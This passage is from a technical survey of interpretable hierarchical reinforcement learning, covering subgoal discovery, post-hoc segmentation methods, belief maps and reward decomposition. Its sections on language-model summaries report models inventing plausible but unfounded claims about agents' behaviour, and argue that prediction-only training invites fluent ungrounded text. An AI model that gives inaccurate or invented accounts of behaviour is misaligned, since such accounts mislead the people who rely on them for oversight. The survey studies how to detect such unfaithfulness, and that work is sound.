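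*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Multilevel Subgoal Discovery* (Demin and Ponomaryov, 2022) describes an agent that finds its own subgoals and defines them in logic. The agent has to pick up items on a grid in a fixed order, and it learns probabilistic rules. The rule "an item of type 3 is in front, so move and pick it up" often fails because the agent must already have an item of type 2. The algorithm looks for an earlier state that makes such rules more reliable. It accepts a candidate only if the policies' average success rate rises by a set amount, which was 0.2 in the experiments. It then adds a new symbol that means "has reached this state".

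This ties a subgoal closely to its meaning. The symbol is true exactly when the agent's sensors have shown the defining condition and the agent has not since reached a higher goal, which resets the symbol. The agent keeps the symbol only because it improves the predictions. The drawback is that the agent consists of rules rather than a deep network. The tests were also preliminary and used at most three types of item.

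Other systems described as "hierarchical" or "interpretable" provide less than these words suggest. *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu, 2021) presents an agent for text adventure games that stores what it has read as a graph of facts, such as "egg is interactable". It comments on each move by reporting the facts to which its network gives the most weight. The hierarchy is in how the network weights parts of this graph, and the agent has no high level that picks subtasks.

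Those comments can't explain why the agent picks up a lamp long before it reaches a dark room. To explain such actions, Peng and colleagues analyse hundreds of recorded games afterwards. One filter picks out steps that regularly occur together, such as taking the egg and opening it. A second uses a language model trained on human play to keep the steps a person would probably take. Participants preferred explanations that had gone through this second filter, but it selects for plausibility to people rather than faithfulness.

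*Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* (Zhu, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2026) presents LOKI, a method that learns skills from recorded demonstrations without subtask labels. LOKI was given 71 recordings of a simulated robot arm in a kitchen, each labelled only with which of three tasks it showed. It cuts the recordings where the behaviour seems to change, groups similar pieces into skills, and trains a low-level policy to imitate each skill. It also learns to predict when a skill should stop, with 93.7% accuracy when errors of up to four steps either way are allowed.

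The groups matched familiar subtasks such as opening the microwave, but Zhu and colleagues showed this by comparing the groups with the benchmark's labels, which a new dataset may not have. They also force all recordings of a task into one standard sequence of skills, which the finished robot always follows. Its log is easy to read, but it contains the same entries whatever state the kitchen is in.

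### Does the low level follow the pick?

In a two-level policy, the higher level chooses a subtask, and that choice either selects which network acts next or enters a shared network as an input. A log of these choices therefore records part of the policy's actual computation, unlike an observer's guess about which subtask a flat policy is pursuing. However, a shared network can learn to ignore the input, in which case the logged subtask may not affect what the agent does.

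An experiment by Shu and colleagues is a good example, although they designed it to test something else. They trained a flat policy and a hierarchical one on instructions such as "get blue" in rooms that held only the requested block. Both succeeded almost every time. When the rooms also held other blocks, the hierarchical policy succeeded in 94% of cases and the flat one in 29%. The flat policy had always received the colour as an input, but it never needed the colour during training, so it had apparently learned to go to whatever block was there.

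The same could happen to a low-level policy whose training never requires it to tell one subgoal from another. The hierarchical policy avoided this because it could use a "find" skill that already distinguished colours. Engineers can check for this by keeping the state fixed, changing the subgoal and seeing whether the action changes, as Rietz and colleagues did in their arena.

A low level can also use the high level's pick and still complete a different subtask. Han and colleagues found that their agent often picked up the coffee by accident on its way to the office. The high level then got no credit for choosing "coffee", because it had chosen "office". To fix this, they rewrite the training records so that the high level appears to have picked whatever the agent completed next. Without this step, the agent struggled to learn even the simple coffee task. But because of the rewriting, the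 high level learns the value of "coffee" partly from steps on which the low level was trying to reach the office.

### When the name stops fitting

A subtask's name usually describes its stopping condition or the reward used to train it, neither of which determines how the low level completes the subtask. If a low level called "fetch the key" were a wall-follower like the one described earlier, the log entry would be correct about where the subtask ended but misleading about how the agent found the key.

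A subtask can even fail to reach its stated end. In Montezuma's Revenge, one subtask was to go from the lower right ladder to the left of the skull. Its success rate reached 90% and then quickly fell to zero, which Lyu and colleagues attributed to the instability of deep Q-learning. The subtask's name and formal definition stayed the same throughout. Because the meta-controller kept measuring success, the planner dropped the subtask. A system without this check would have kept logging a skill that no longer existed. In Minecraft, "find" sometimes ended before the agent had found the block, and the level above had to call it a second time. A reader of the log could see from the repeated call that something had gone wrong.

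Sometimes every subtask does what its definition requires, but a definition is wrong. In Dietterich's two-room example, a seemingly natural definition ends the right-hand room's subtask when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most squares a door is closer than the goal, so the robot leaves, re-enters from the left room and leaves again, forever. Dietterich reports that such mistakes are easy to make and can be hard to avoid in more complex problems. A programmer reading the log would easily see the two subtasks succeeding in endless alternation, so the explanation would help even though the policy is useless.

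### Options without distinct roles

When nobody defines the subtasks, the policy's choice among them may carry no information. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, studied a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk through mazes and push blocks. One of their agents used five options, all trained on the reward for the overall task, so the training objective didn't give them different jobs. Some researchers expect options to specialise anyway.

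Nachum and colleagues then removed the high level. They trained five flat policies on the task reward and switched between them at random while gathering experience. This method performed about as well as hierarchical learning on three of the four tasks. An agent can evidently gain from having several policies even when the task isn't sensibly divided between them, and in that case a log of which policy was active would not help explain the agent's behaviour.

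In the extreme case, options collapse. One way this can happen is that a single option learns the whole task, so the high level picks it every time and the log repeats one entry. Reward alone doesn't prevent this, because a flat policy can be optimal whenever the agent observes everything relevant.

Alternatively, the options may shrink to single steps. An agent that can reconsider after every action has more freedom than one that must finish each subtask it starts. Dietterich used this freedom to improve a trained MAXQ policy, by letting the agent choose again at each step. If an agent also learns when its options should stop, it can learn to stop them after one step for the same reason. In the grid world, the log would then have twelve entries, one for each action, so the subtasks would not make it any shorter than a list of actions.

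The experiments with the four-legged robot are only indirect evidence of collapse. They show that useful options need not have distinct roles, but they did not measure whether the options became identical, and the options could not shrink because each pick lasted a fixed number of steps. A fixed length also makes the policy harder to explain. With picks of ten steps, the baseline in those experiments, the first pick in the grid world would have no simple name because it would cover fetching the key, opening the door and taking three steps along the corridor.

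Subgoals can also be hard to interpret when they are numbers. In another of the robot's hierarchies, the high level outputs a target position and the low level tries to reach it. To keep their comparison simple, Nachum and colleagues used x and y coordinates as targets, which anyone can mark on a map. They note that the method also works well when the agent learns its own representation of goals. But the agent isn't rewarded for making that representation understandable to people, so its subgoals may be lists of numbers that nobody can interpret. Lyu and colleagues make a similar complaint about options that an algorithm derives from the structure of the environment.

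### What readable subtasks cost

According to the 1996 survey, hierarchical solutions often perform slightly worse than the best possible policy but are faster to learn and need less computation. The robot that takes the wrong door is an example. Well-chosen subtasks can also improve performance, as they did in Montezuma's Revenge and Minecraft, where the flat alternatives did much worse.

The drawback is clearest in the kitchen tasks. Zhu and colleagues measured how accurately each policy predicted the next step of demonstrations it had not seen. The error was 2.09 for a flat policy that knew only which task it was doing, 6.94 and 7.76 for the two versions of LOKI, and 10.6 and 12.9 for two earlier skill-discovery methods. These errors measure only one-step prediction, so a policy with a larger error may still complete the task. The drawback was small for the text-game agent, which earned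 28.2% of the available score on average, against 30.8% for the best comparable agent. However, its readable part is the graph of facts, not a set of subtasks.

Engineers also have less to gain in performance from keeping a hierarchy than the successes of hierarchical agents suggest. Nachum and colleagues trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside a hierarchical one, drawing 70% of its training experience from its own actions and 30% from the hierarchical agent's. When its training also added up rewards over three steps at a time, the shadow agent did about as well as the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks and slightly worse on the other. A flat agent trained only on its own experience made almost no progress.

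They conclude that the hierarchy helped mainly by improving exploration. They tested only a few designs on similar tasks, and did not test whether subtasks help an agent adapt to new situations, where the Minecraft results suggest a benefit. But on tasks like these, an engineer could use a hierarchy to gather experience, train a flat policy on it, and deploy only the flat policy. That policy would perform about as well, but it would make no subtask choices to log.

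## How are subtasks read off a policy that was trained without them?

A flat policy contains no record of subtasks, so an analyst has to reconstruct them, usually from recorded episodes that list each state and the action the policy took there. Some analysts can also query the policy in new states or look up its value function. A post-hoc method uses this data to group states and mark where each stretch of behaviour ends. The method or a person then names each stretch.

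### Grouping the states

An abstract policy graph is a map of a policy. Each node is a group of states that the policy treats alike, and each arrow gives the probability of passing from one group to another in one action. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, build the graph from a policy, its value function, a set of recorded transitions and a list of yes-or-no features of the states, such as "has the key". Their algorithm has five steps:

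1. Discard any recorded transition in which the policy would now choose a different action.
2. Put the remaining states into one group per action.
3. In each group, compute the importance of each feature as (v₀ − v₁)√(p₀p₁). Here v₀ and v₁ are the average values of the states without and with the feature, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of such states.
4. Find the largest importance in any group, ignoring its sign, and split that group by that feature. Repeat until no importance exceeds a threshold ε.
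5. Count the recorded transitions between groups to estimate the probabilities.

In the grid world, the twelve states are first grouped by action into four "up", four "right", one "open" and three "down". Two of the "right" states come before the door opens and two come after. With γ = 0.9, these pairs have average values of 0.50 and 0.69, so the feature "door open" has an importance of 0.19 × √(½ × ½), or about 0.09. If ε is 0.05, the algorithm splits the "right" group and the graph has five nodes.

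If ε is 0.1, the group stays whole. In the graph, a "right" step is then followed by another "right" with probability ½, "open" with probability ¼ and "down" with probability ¼. The graph therefore includes a path from "up" to "right" to "down" that reaches the exit without opening the door, which the agent never does. This error occurs because the graph's transition probabilities depend only on the current group.

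Even the better graph has no node for "walk to the exit". The algorithm never merges states with different actions, so this subtask is a path through two nodes, and the reader has to notice that they belong together. Using values is also a shortcut. Topin and Veloso reason that states with similar values probably lead to similar futures, but they note that another measure could replace value.

*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2022) groups states by where the policy goes from them. The length of each one-step move is −log of its probability under the policy, so the shortest path between two states is also the most likely. A clustering algorithm then forms "meta-states", groups of states with likely paths between them. The algorithm also adds a state to a group if many of the paths leaving the group pass through that state.

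Within each group, the method next picks "strategic states", which serve as subgoals. It favours states that lie on many outgoing paths and penalises picking several that are close together. The group that contains the final goal gets that goal as its only strategic state.

The grid-world episode has thirteen states, including the exit. If the groups match our three subtasks, the "no key" group has four states, and nine lie outside it. The last square before the key is on the paths from the other three squares to all nine outside states, so its count is 3 × 9 = 27. The earlier squares have counts of 18, 9 and 0. By the same calculation, the square beside the shut door has the highest count in the second group. The explanation would be that the agent heads for the key, then the door, then the exit.

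But the clustering might not produce these groups. Every step on this route is certain, so the path probabilities don't mark the key as a boundary, and dividing the route one step earlier would work about as well. The result changes if the analyst includes the rest of the room, because the policy then leads from fourteen squares to a single key, which becomes a natural meeting point. In large games, Luss and colleagues include only the states within a chosen number of moves of the current one, and the choice of number can affect which subgoals appear.

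Their main example is an agent that crosses four connected rooms, where their method recovers the rooms as groups and the doorways as strategic states. A decision tree groups the same squares by action, and a third method, designed to compress the state space, groups them another way. The rooms are by far the easiest grouping to understand. However, any agent that changes rooms has to use a doorway, so finding a doorway on every path is weak evidence that the policy treats it as a goal.

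### Testing a guess about the agent's purpose

*Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) presents a method in which the analyst guesses a purpose and then checks how often the agent fulfils it. The method needs only recordings of the agent's behaviour, with no access to the network or the reward. The analyst describes each state with a few true-or-false statements, and the method counts how often each described state leads to each action and next state.

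The analyst then proposes a "desire", which consists of a set of states and an action to take in them. For "open the door", the states are those in which the agent stands at the shut door with the key, and the action is "open". The intention I_d(s) is the probability that the agent will fulfil desire d from state s, summed over every path that leads to fulfilment. The algorithm computes it backwards, starting from the states where the agent can fulfil the desire and passing the probability on to the states before them until the amounts become negligible.

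Finally, the analyst sets a commitment threshold C, and the method attributes the intention to the agent only in states where I_d(s) is at least C. Coverage, which the paper calls interpretability, is the share of time the agent spends in those states. Reliability is the average probability, over that time, that the agent goes on to fulfil the desire.

Suppose an analyst records 100 episodes of an unreliable agent in the grid world. It picks up the key in 80 of them, carries it to the door in 60 and opens the door in 54, after which it always reaches the exit. The other episodes stop at the end of a stage. The intention to open the door is therefore 54/60 = 0.90 at the door, 54/80 = 0.68 on the way there with the key, and 54/100 = 0.54 before the agent has the key. If each stage takes as many steps as on the shortest route, the recordings contain 60 steps at the door, 160 on the way there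 with the key, 400 before the agent has the key, and 270 in the corridor.

| Threshold | Where the agent "intends to open the door" | Coverage | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | at the door | 7% | 90% |
| 0.6 | also on the way there with the key | 25% | 74% |
| 0.5 | also before it has the key | 70% | 61% |

Lowering the threshold explains more of the behaviour but makes the explanation wrong more often. Adding desires can improve both coverage and reliability, though in this example it improves only coverage. With the threshold still at 0.7, adding "fetch the key" and "reach the exit" raises coverage from 7% to 82%, while reliability falls only from 90% to 88%. The policy and the recordings are unchanged, so the whole difference comes from the analyst's list of desires.

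Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method on Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver onion soup. They recorded 1,500 episodes of each pair and proposed three desires, which were to start cooking, to continue cooking and to serve. In one kitchen, at a threshold of 0.5, the method attributed an intention to one agent 77% of the time, and the agent fulfilled it with a probability of 91%. In another kitchen, the method attributed intentions to the agents that delivered the soup only about 15% of the time, because they appeared idle most of the time.

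The graph can also explain a single action by a desire, if the action raises the probability of fulfilling that desire. In one state, the plan for delivering soup was to interact, go right, go down and interact again, and the probability of delivery rose from 0.82 to 0.89 to 1 before the last action. Gaps in an explanation can also be informative. For one agent, the method found no intention from about step 200 to step 280 of an episode, and the agent was stuck during that time because its partner was not passing it a plate.

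I_d(s) only forecasts whether a desire will be fulfilled, so calling it an "intention" overstates what it shows. An agent that chose its actions at random also had highly reliable intentions in the rare states where random actions soon fulfilled a desire. For the same reason, the wall-follower would get a perfect score for "fetch the key" in ordinary episodes.

### Showing clips of similar behaviour

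Some methods find subtasks but leave the viewer to name them. *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents’ Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) explains Atari game agents with video clips from a memory of 60,000 recorded observations and actions. For a skill explanation, an existing clustering algorithm first divides the recordings into skills using the agent's network activations. The method then identifies the agent's current skill, finds an earlier example of it with a similar game state, and plays that example. The clip can start before the matching moment to show how the agent got there.

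A plan explanation adds a written description to the clip. A person watches and labels examples of each skill, and the method estimates how often one skill follows another. A simpler variant skips the segmentation, finds the most similar recorded states and plays the next 50 frames from each, about five seconds of video.

If a skill is a real unit of behaviour, its examples should resemble one another. Towers measures this with a skill alignment metric, adapted from an algorithm that biologists use to compare DNA sequences. It fills in a table of scores for two lists of actions, with zeros along the edges:

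H(i, j) = max{H(i−1, j−1) + s, H(i−1, j) − 1, H(i, j−1) − 1, 0}

Here s is 1 if action i in the first list matches action j in the second, and 0 otherwise. Skipping an action subtracts 1 from the score. The alignment is the highest score in the table divided by the length of the shorter list, so it lies between 0 and 1. For example, "up, up, up, up" and "up, up, right, up" have three matches and an alignment of 0.75.

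Towers used four episodes of an agent playing Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to hit a ball. A person divided the episodes into three skills (waiting, moving left to hit the ball and moving right to hit it), and the algorithm divided them into four. Towers then compared 200 random pairs of examples for each combination of skills.

| Segmentation | Skill | Alignment with its own examples | Highest alignment with another skill |
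|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | Waiting | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| By hand | Moving left | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| By hand | Moving right | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| By algorithm | Skill 0 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| By algorithm | Skill 1 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| By algorithm | Skill 2 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| By algorithm | Skill 3 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Examples of each hand-made skill resembled each other more than they resembled examples of any other skill. This was not true of two of the four algorithmic skills, and their lengths ranged from a single action to several hundred. The comparison shows how coherent each segmentation is, rather than how many boundaries the two share, but they clearly identify different skills.

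This doesn't prove that the person was right. The metric counts shared actions, which favors the hand-made skills because they are defined largely by the action the agent takes, while the clustering algorithm ignored actions. The metric can also fail on skills that have a purpose. An agent that starts in the bottom left corner of our grid fetches the key with "up, up, up, up", while one that starts in the top right corner of the room uses "left, left". Both sequences carry out the same subtask, but their alignment is 0.

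### Asking a language model for a summary

A language model can summarize recordings of an agent's behavior in prose that reads like a person's. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) runs an agent for 50 episodes and uses hand-written rules to convert every observation and action into text. GPT-4 Turbo receives this text with a description of the environment and writes ten summaries of the policy. The method represents each summary as a list of numbers, averages the lists, and keeps the summary that is fifth closest to the average. Summaries near the average tend to be general, while those far from it tend to dwell on details.

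One test environment had a key and a locked door. According to the language model's summaries, one agent turned toward the nearest key or door, while another, which could see only nearby squares, followed the wall on its right. Admoni and colleagues compared the summaries with human ones instead of testing such claims by moving the key. They asked six graduate students in reinforcement learning to watch about two minutes of video per agent and write their own summaries. The model's summaries covered 81% of the students' points. The students then judged the model's points that they had not made themselves. Overall, they agreed with 82% of the model's points, counting partial agreement as half.

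The remaining 18% is a rough measure of invented content. All the students who assessed one summary rejected its claim that the agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". Checking would happen inside the agent, so no video could have confirmed it. The figure may be too high, because two minutes of video may not show a rare behaviour that the summary describes correctly, or too low, because a student may accept an invented reason that sounds right.

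*From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as drawing on the language model's knowledge of the world. That knowledge can also cause errors when an agent behaves unusually. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, using a simulated search-and-rescue task. They had written the agents' rules, so they knew the correct explanations. Some agents cleared rubble and rescued victims as soon as they found them, while others explored every room first.

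In some states, exploring and rescuing agents make the same move, and only their next move differs. GPT-4 explained 20 such moves by exploring agents. Given samples of the agents' states and actions, it identified the strategy in none of the 20 cases, because it misidentified the agents as rescuing. Given the relevant rules from a decision tree trained to copy the agent, it identified the strategy in 18, which is a large difference, though from a small sample. The tree helped less with finding the subgoal, as the explanations named the correct location in only 35% of these cases.

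A third group of agents followed a fixed path and ignored both rubble and victims. Given samples of their behaviour, GPT-4 predicted the next action correctly in 65% of cases but never gave the right reason for the action.

Zhang and colleagues also counted invented statements by hand. Explanations based on the decision tree contained far fewer than those based on raw samples. Explanations based on raw samples sometimes contained more than those GPT-4 wrote with no information about the agent's behaviour, apparently because GPT-4 made more cautious claims when it had less information. The rate of invention did not correlate significantly with how well GPT-4 could predict the agent's next action from the explanation.

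*MaxIM* (2026) argues that, in summaries generally, a prediction usually needs only a small part of the text, so many different texts can support the same prediction. If training rewards only the prediction, a language model can fill the rest with fluent text that fits the prediction but has no basis in the record. In the grid world, "the agent will go up" takes five words, and everything after them could be false without making the prediction worse.

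People may not catch these inventions either. Zhang and colleagues asked 29 participants to flag false information or illogical reasoning, and found no significant relationship between which explanations the participants flagged and which contained inventions. The estimate had a wide margin of error, so the study does not rule out that people can spot inventions.

Newer language models may interpret recordings better than GPT-4, which is now old. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), a language model received sequences of numbered actions and observations without meaningful names, and inferred that one action picked up an item and another put it down. But the effects of an action are visible in the next observation, whereas an ambiguous move does not show which strategy produced it, however capable the model is.

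Other recent systems use language models to produce more structured output than a summary. In *OPID* (2026), a model reads each finished run and writes one skill for the whole run and others for particular steps. A successful run yields a reusable workflow, and a failed one yields a rule about what to avoid. These skills are meant to train the agent further, so a skill can be useful without correctly describing why the agent acted as it did.

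*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a reward function as code and improves it by repeated search until it fits recorded expert behaviour. People can read this code and run it on new episodes, which makes a mistaken guess about the goal easier to find than in prose.

### Summarising several agents

When several agents act independently, their subtasks may have no single order. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) summarise an episode with a Hasse diagram, a chart whose arrows show which tasks come before which. Their algorithm uses rewards and changes of state to identify the sequence of tasks that each agent completed. It creates one node per task, lists the agents that took part, and draws an arrow to it from each agent's previous task. It then removes every arrow that a longer path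 makes redundant.

Suppose one robot fetches a key while another clears rubble, and then they open a heavy door together. The diagram has arrows from the key and the rubble to the door, but none between the key and the rubble, because neither robot's record shows which came first. Boggess and colleagues proved that the diagram contains each agent's full sequence of tasks and no path that contradicts it.

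This guarantee covers only one episode. In a search-and-rescue environment with nine agents and seven tasks, the diagrams had 8 nodes, compared with 534 for a baseline adapted from abstract policy graphs, but each diagram covered one episode and the baseline covered 100. Boggess and colleagues suggest showing the most frequent diagram to represent future behaviour, but those 100 episodes produced 100 different diagrams, so none was more frequent than the others.

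They also combine diagrams to answer questions such as "When do agents 2 and 4 complete task C?" The answer separates conditions that must hold from those that may be needed. In a simulated warehouse with four agents and 19 tasks, one such answer listed no certain conditions and 153 possible ones. This reflected the uncertainty accurately, but a person could hardly use a list that long.

### One episode, several segmentations

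The twelve actions in the grid world can be divided in many ways, depending on how the analyst describes the states.

| What the description records | Resulting pieces |
|---|---|
| whether the agent has the key and whether the door is open | up, up, up, up / right, right, open / right, right, down, down, down |
| only whether the door is open | up, up, up, up, right, right, open / right, right, down, down, down |
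| which wall the agent is following | up, up, up, up / right, right, open, right, right / down, down, down |
| the door's state and the agent's next action | up, up, up, up / right, right / open / right, right / down, down, down |

All four fit the recording, so the analyst cannot use it to tell an agent that goes for the key (first row) from the wall-follower (third row). If the analyst never records whether the agent has the key, no later step of the method can find the key as a subgoal.

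Every method in this section depends on such choices, although they enter at different points.

| Method | What comes from the policy or its recordings | What the analyst chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract policy graph | actions, values, transitions | features, splitting threshold |
| Strategic states | likely paths | number of groups, trade-off weights, how far ahead to look |
| Intention-aware policy graph | frequencies of actions and next states | state description, candidate desires, commitment threshold |
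| Skill explanation | network activations, recorded clips | clustering method, range of settings to search |
| Language-model summary | recorded episodes | wording of the captions, prompt, rule for picking a summary |
| Hasse diagram | order in which agents complete tasks | list of tasks, which agents to include |

Settling these choices with a score, such as how accurately a state description predicts the next action, can mislead. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns a reward for going up at a green light and a penalty for going up at a red one. It always goes up at green, always goes left at yellow, and picks any direction except up at red. Green is rare. A description that only separates green from the other two colours preserves everything that matters for the reward. But one that only separates red from the other two scores better, because it leaves less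 average uncertainty about the agent's next action.

In Overcooked, they compared four descriptions of increasing detail, and again none was clearly best. For one agent, the most detailed description reduced the uncertainty about its next action from 1.68 to 1.43 bits, but increased the uncertainty about the next state from 0.44 to 1.02 bits because there were more states to tell apart.

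## What cannot be recovered from values or behaviour alone?

Some disagreements about an agent's subtasks would remain even with a better description of the states, because the data may not contain the answer. Researchers have proved that an agent's learned values and its recorded actions are each insufficient to answer some questions, although one of the proofs is narrower than it first appears.

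### Two routes worth the same

One way to explain an agent's action is to describe the future states the agent expects to reach by taking it. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that nobody can recover these states from the values of an agent trained in the usual way. Their proof uses a problem with two decisions and no discounting. The first action earns no reward and leads to an upper state if it is "up" or a lower state if it is "down". The second action ends the episode and earns a reward of 1 or 2.

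| Route | First reward | Second reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| up, up | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| up, down | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| down, up | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| down, down | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Under an optimal policy, both first actions are worth 2. The starting state is therefore also worth 2, and we cannot tell from that value whether the agent will take the upper or the lower route. According to Theorem 1, this ambiguity rules out a post-hoc interpretation in any environment with several optimal policies. Yau and colleagues conclude that engineers must collect the information needed for interpretation during training.

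The theorem doesn't support such a broad conclusion. It applies only when optimal policies tie, and many ties don't change the subtasks. In the grid world, the agent has only one shortest route to the key from the starting corner, but fifteen from the bottom right corner. Those fifteen have the same value, and all of them fetch the key. A tie would matter more for the office agent if fetching the coffee first were as good as fetching the mail first.

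The proof also concerns only a single number. Someone with the whole table of optimal Q-values and the rules of the environment can recover the reward for an action by subtracting the best value in the next state from the action's value. In the example, this gives 2 − 2 = 0 for either first action and 2 for the better second action, which is enough to reconstruct both routes. Because the routes are tied, the values don't determine which one the agent takes. If the agent breaks ties by a fixed rule, we can apply that rule, but if it chooses at random, there is no single expected route.

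The theorem also doesn't rule out running the policy to see what it does. One episode shows which route the agent takes, and many episodes show how often it takes each. Ruggeri and colleagues trained predictors for a taxi's existing policy to forecast its pickups and drop-offs, so explanations based on expected outcomes don't always have to be learned during the policy's original training.

### Belief maps

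Yau and colleagues' remedy is the belief map, which records expected future visits while the agent learns. For a state s and an action a, the map H(s, a) lists every state and action, with the discounted number of times the agent expects to visit each one after taking a in s. Whenever Q-learning updates Q(s, a), it also updates the map:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1(s, a) + γH(s′, a⁺) − H(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, s′ is the next state, and a⁺ is the action with the highest Q-value in s′. The term 1(s, a) is a map with a 1 at the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. Q-learning updates its values by the same rule, with the reward in place of 1(s, a).

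A belief map is consistent with the Q-values if multiplying it by the reward map, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives the Q-value:

Σ H(s, a)[x, b] × R(x, b) = Q(s, a), summed over every state x and action b

Suppose the agent in the two-decision problem goes "up, up" twice, with a learning rate of ½ and an update after each action. The map for its first action then holds 0.75 for "up" at the start and 0.25 for "up" in the upper state. Multiplying these entries by their rewards, 0 and 2, and adding the results gives 0.5, which is also the current Q-value. After long training, both entries reach 1 and the Q-value reaches 2. The map for "down" gives the same total through the lower state, so the two first actions have different maps but equal Q-values.

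Yau and colleagues proved that this consistency holds throughout training if both tables start at zero. Both sides of the equation are then zero at the start, and each update changes them in the same way. If the map starts with random numbers, the equation may not hold early in training, but the map still converges to the true visits.

In the grid world, the map for "up" in the starting corner holds 0.73 for the step onto the key, 0.53 for opening the door and 0.31 for the step onto the exit. Only the last of these earns a reward, so the Q-value is 0.31 and doesn't show the key or the door. The map shows both, which makes it more useful for an explanation by subtasks. But it records only which steps the agent is expected to take, not why it takes them, so an agent that had learned to follow the left-hand wall would have the same map in this corner.

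The maps can also reveal what a simulation would miss. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent well and another on a small, fixed set of recorded games. The second agent's map gave more weight to going bust after taking a card, which explained why it stopped taking cards too early. Simulated games would show the cautious play but not the mistaken expectation behind it. In a taxi environment, the maps for the best and second-best actions showed two different but equally good routes, so the ambiguity in the theorem occurs in practice.

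The proof does not extend to deep networks, because their random starting weights break its first step. For deep networks, Yau and colleagues train a second network to predict the visits. They report useful maps but warn that the maps could misrepresent an agent's intention. The method suits small problems best, since the map needs an entry for every state. For a pole-balancing task, they divided the possible positions and speeds into 162 cells.

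Yau and colleagues also state that they do not try to understand the internal computations behind a Q-value. This hardly matters when the values are stored in tables, because the map goes through the same updates as the values and shows exactly what they sum. In the deep version, a second network with its own weights produces the map and plays no part in choosing the action, so even an accurate map would not show how the first network computes its Q-values.

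### A reward for each time step

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, keep less information than a belief map but scale to Atari games. Their agent outputs its expected reward for each of the next N steps, plus one number for everything later. This temporal reward decomposition rests on the fact that the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations:

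E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …] = E[R₀] + γE[R₁] + γ²E[R₂] + …

Here R₀ is the reward for the current action, R₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The equation holds even if the rewards depend on one another.

In their example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, "up" is worth 3.26 and "down" is worth 3.52. The decomposition is [0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26] for "up" and [0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81] for "down". The undiscounted totals are equal, so the drone goes down only because the coins come sooner.

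The individual outputs cannot be recovered from their sum, because many different lists add up to 3.26. This also affects training. When Towers and colleagues trained only the sum, the individual outputs did not converge to the right rewards. They therefore train each output separately. For example, they train the prediction for three steps ahead toward the discounted prediction for two steps ahead in the next state.

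They retrained existing Atari agents to produce these outputs. Each new agent learned first from the old agent's recorded experience and then from its own play, with an extra training term that pulled its choices toward the old agent's. In Space Invaders, a retrained agent predicted a reward every eight or nine steps. In Seaquest, the predictions for firing and for waiting differed only in the near future, which suggests that an agent that waited would fire a little later.

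The student is the agent we wanted to explain only if people use it in place of the old agent. Its Q-values were close to the old agent's, and its scores were somewhat higher.

| Game | Old agent | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

A 13% higher score in Ms. Pac-Man means that the two agents don't always play alike. Neither comparison measures how often they choose the same action, and agents with close Q-values can still choose different ones. If engineers deploy the student, its outputs faithfully explain how it compares actions, because they add up to the values it uses to choose. If they keep the old agent, the student is only a surrogate policy, and its predictions need the same checks as any other surrogate's.

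Towers argues that agents implicitly compute beliefs about the future when they predict their total reward. The equation shows that a correct value can be split by time, but this doesn't establish the claim, because a network can learn a single number without representing when each reward will arrive. The decomposition also leaves out anything that earns no reward. In the grid world, it would be eleven zeros followed by 0.31, with nothing to mark the key or the door.

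### Many goals for the same actions

Behaviour has a different gap. A record of actions shows where the agent went, but inferring its goal from that record requires an assumption about how it turns goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this link the planner. A planner p takes a reward function R and produces a policy, and a pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Two such pairs fit the first step in the grid world:

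| Goal | Planner | Action in the starting corner |
|---|---|---|
| hold the key | takes the best action for its goal | up |
| never hold the key | takes the worst action for its goal | up |

These pairs also agree in every other state and environment, because reversing both the goal and the planner cancels out. Any reward function fits any policy, since there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs that policy. All of these accounts have perfect fidelity, but they imply different behaviour if the agent changes. If further training improved their planning, the first agent would fetch the key more reliably and the second would start to avoid it.

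Choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. No pair can be much simpler than the policy, because running the planner on the reward produces the policy. But some useless pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. One such pair combines a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does with a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. A sensible pair has to describe the agent's real goals and errors, which Armstrong and Mindermann expect to take a longer program. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could design one in which the sensible pair has the shortest description.

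Their paper is about inferring what people want, and people's planning is hard to characterise. We know more about a trained agent. Because its training rewarded success, we can usually assume it is competent at something and rule out the planner that always picks the worst action. This assumption comes from knowledge of the training, not from the recorded actions.

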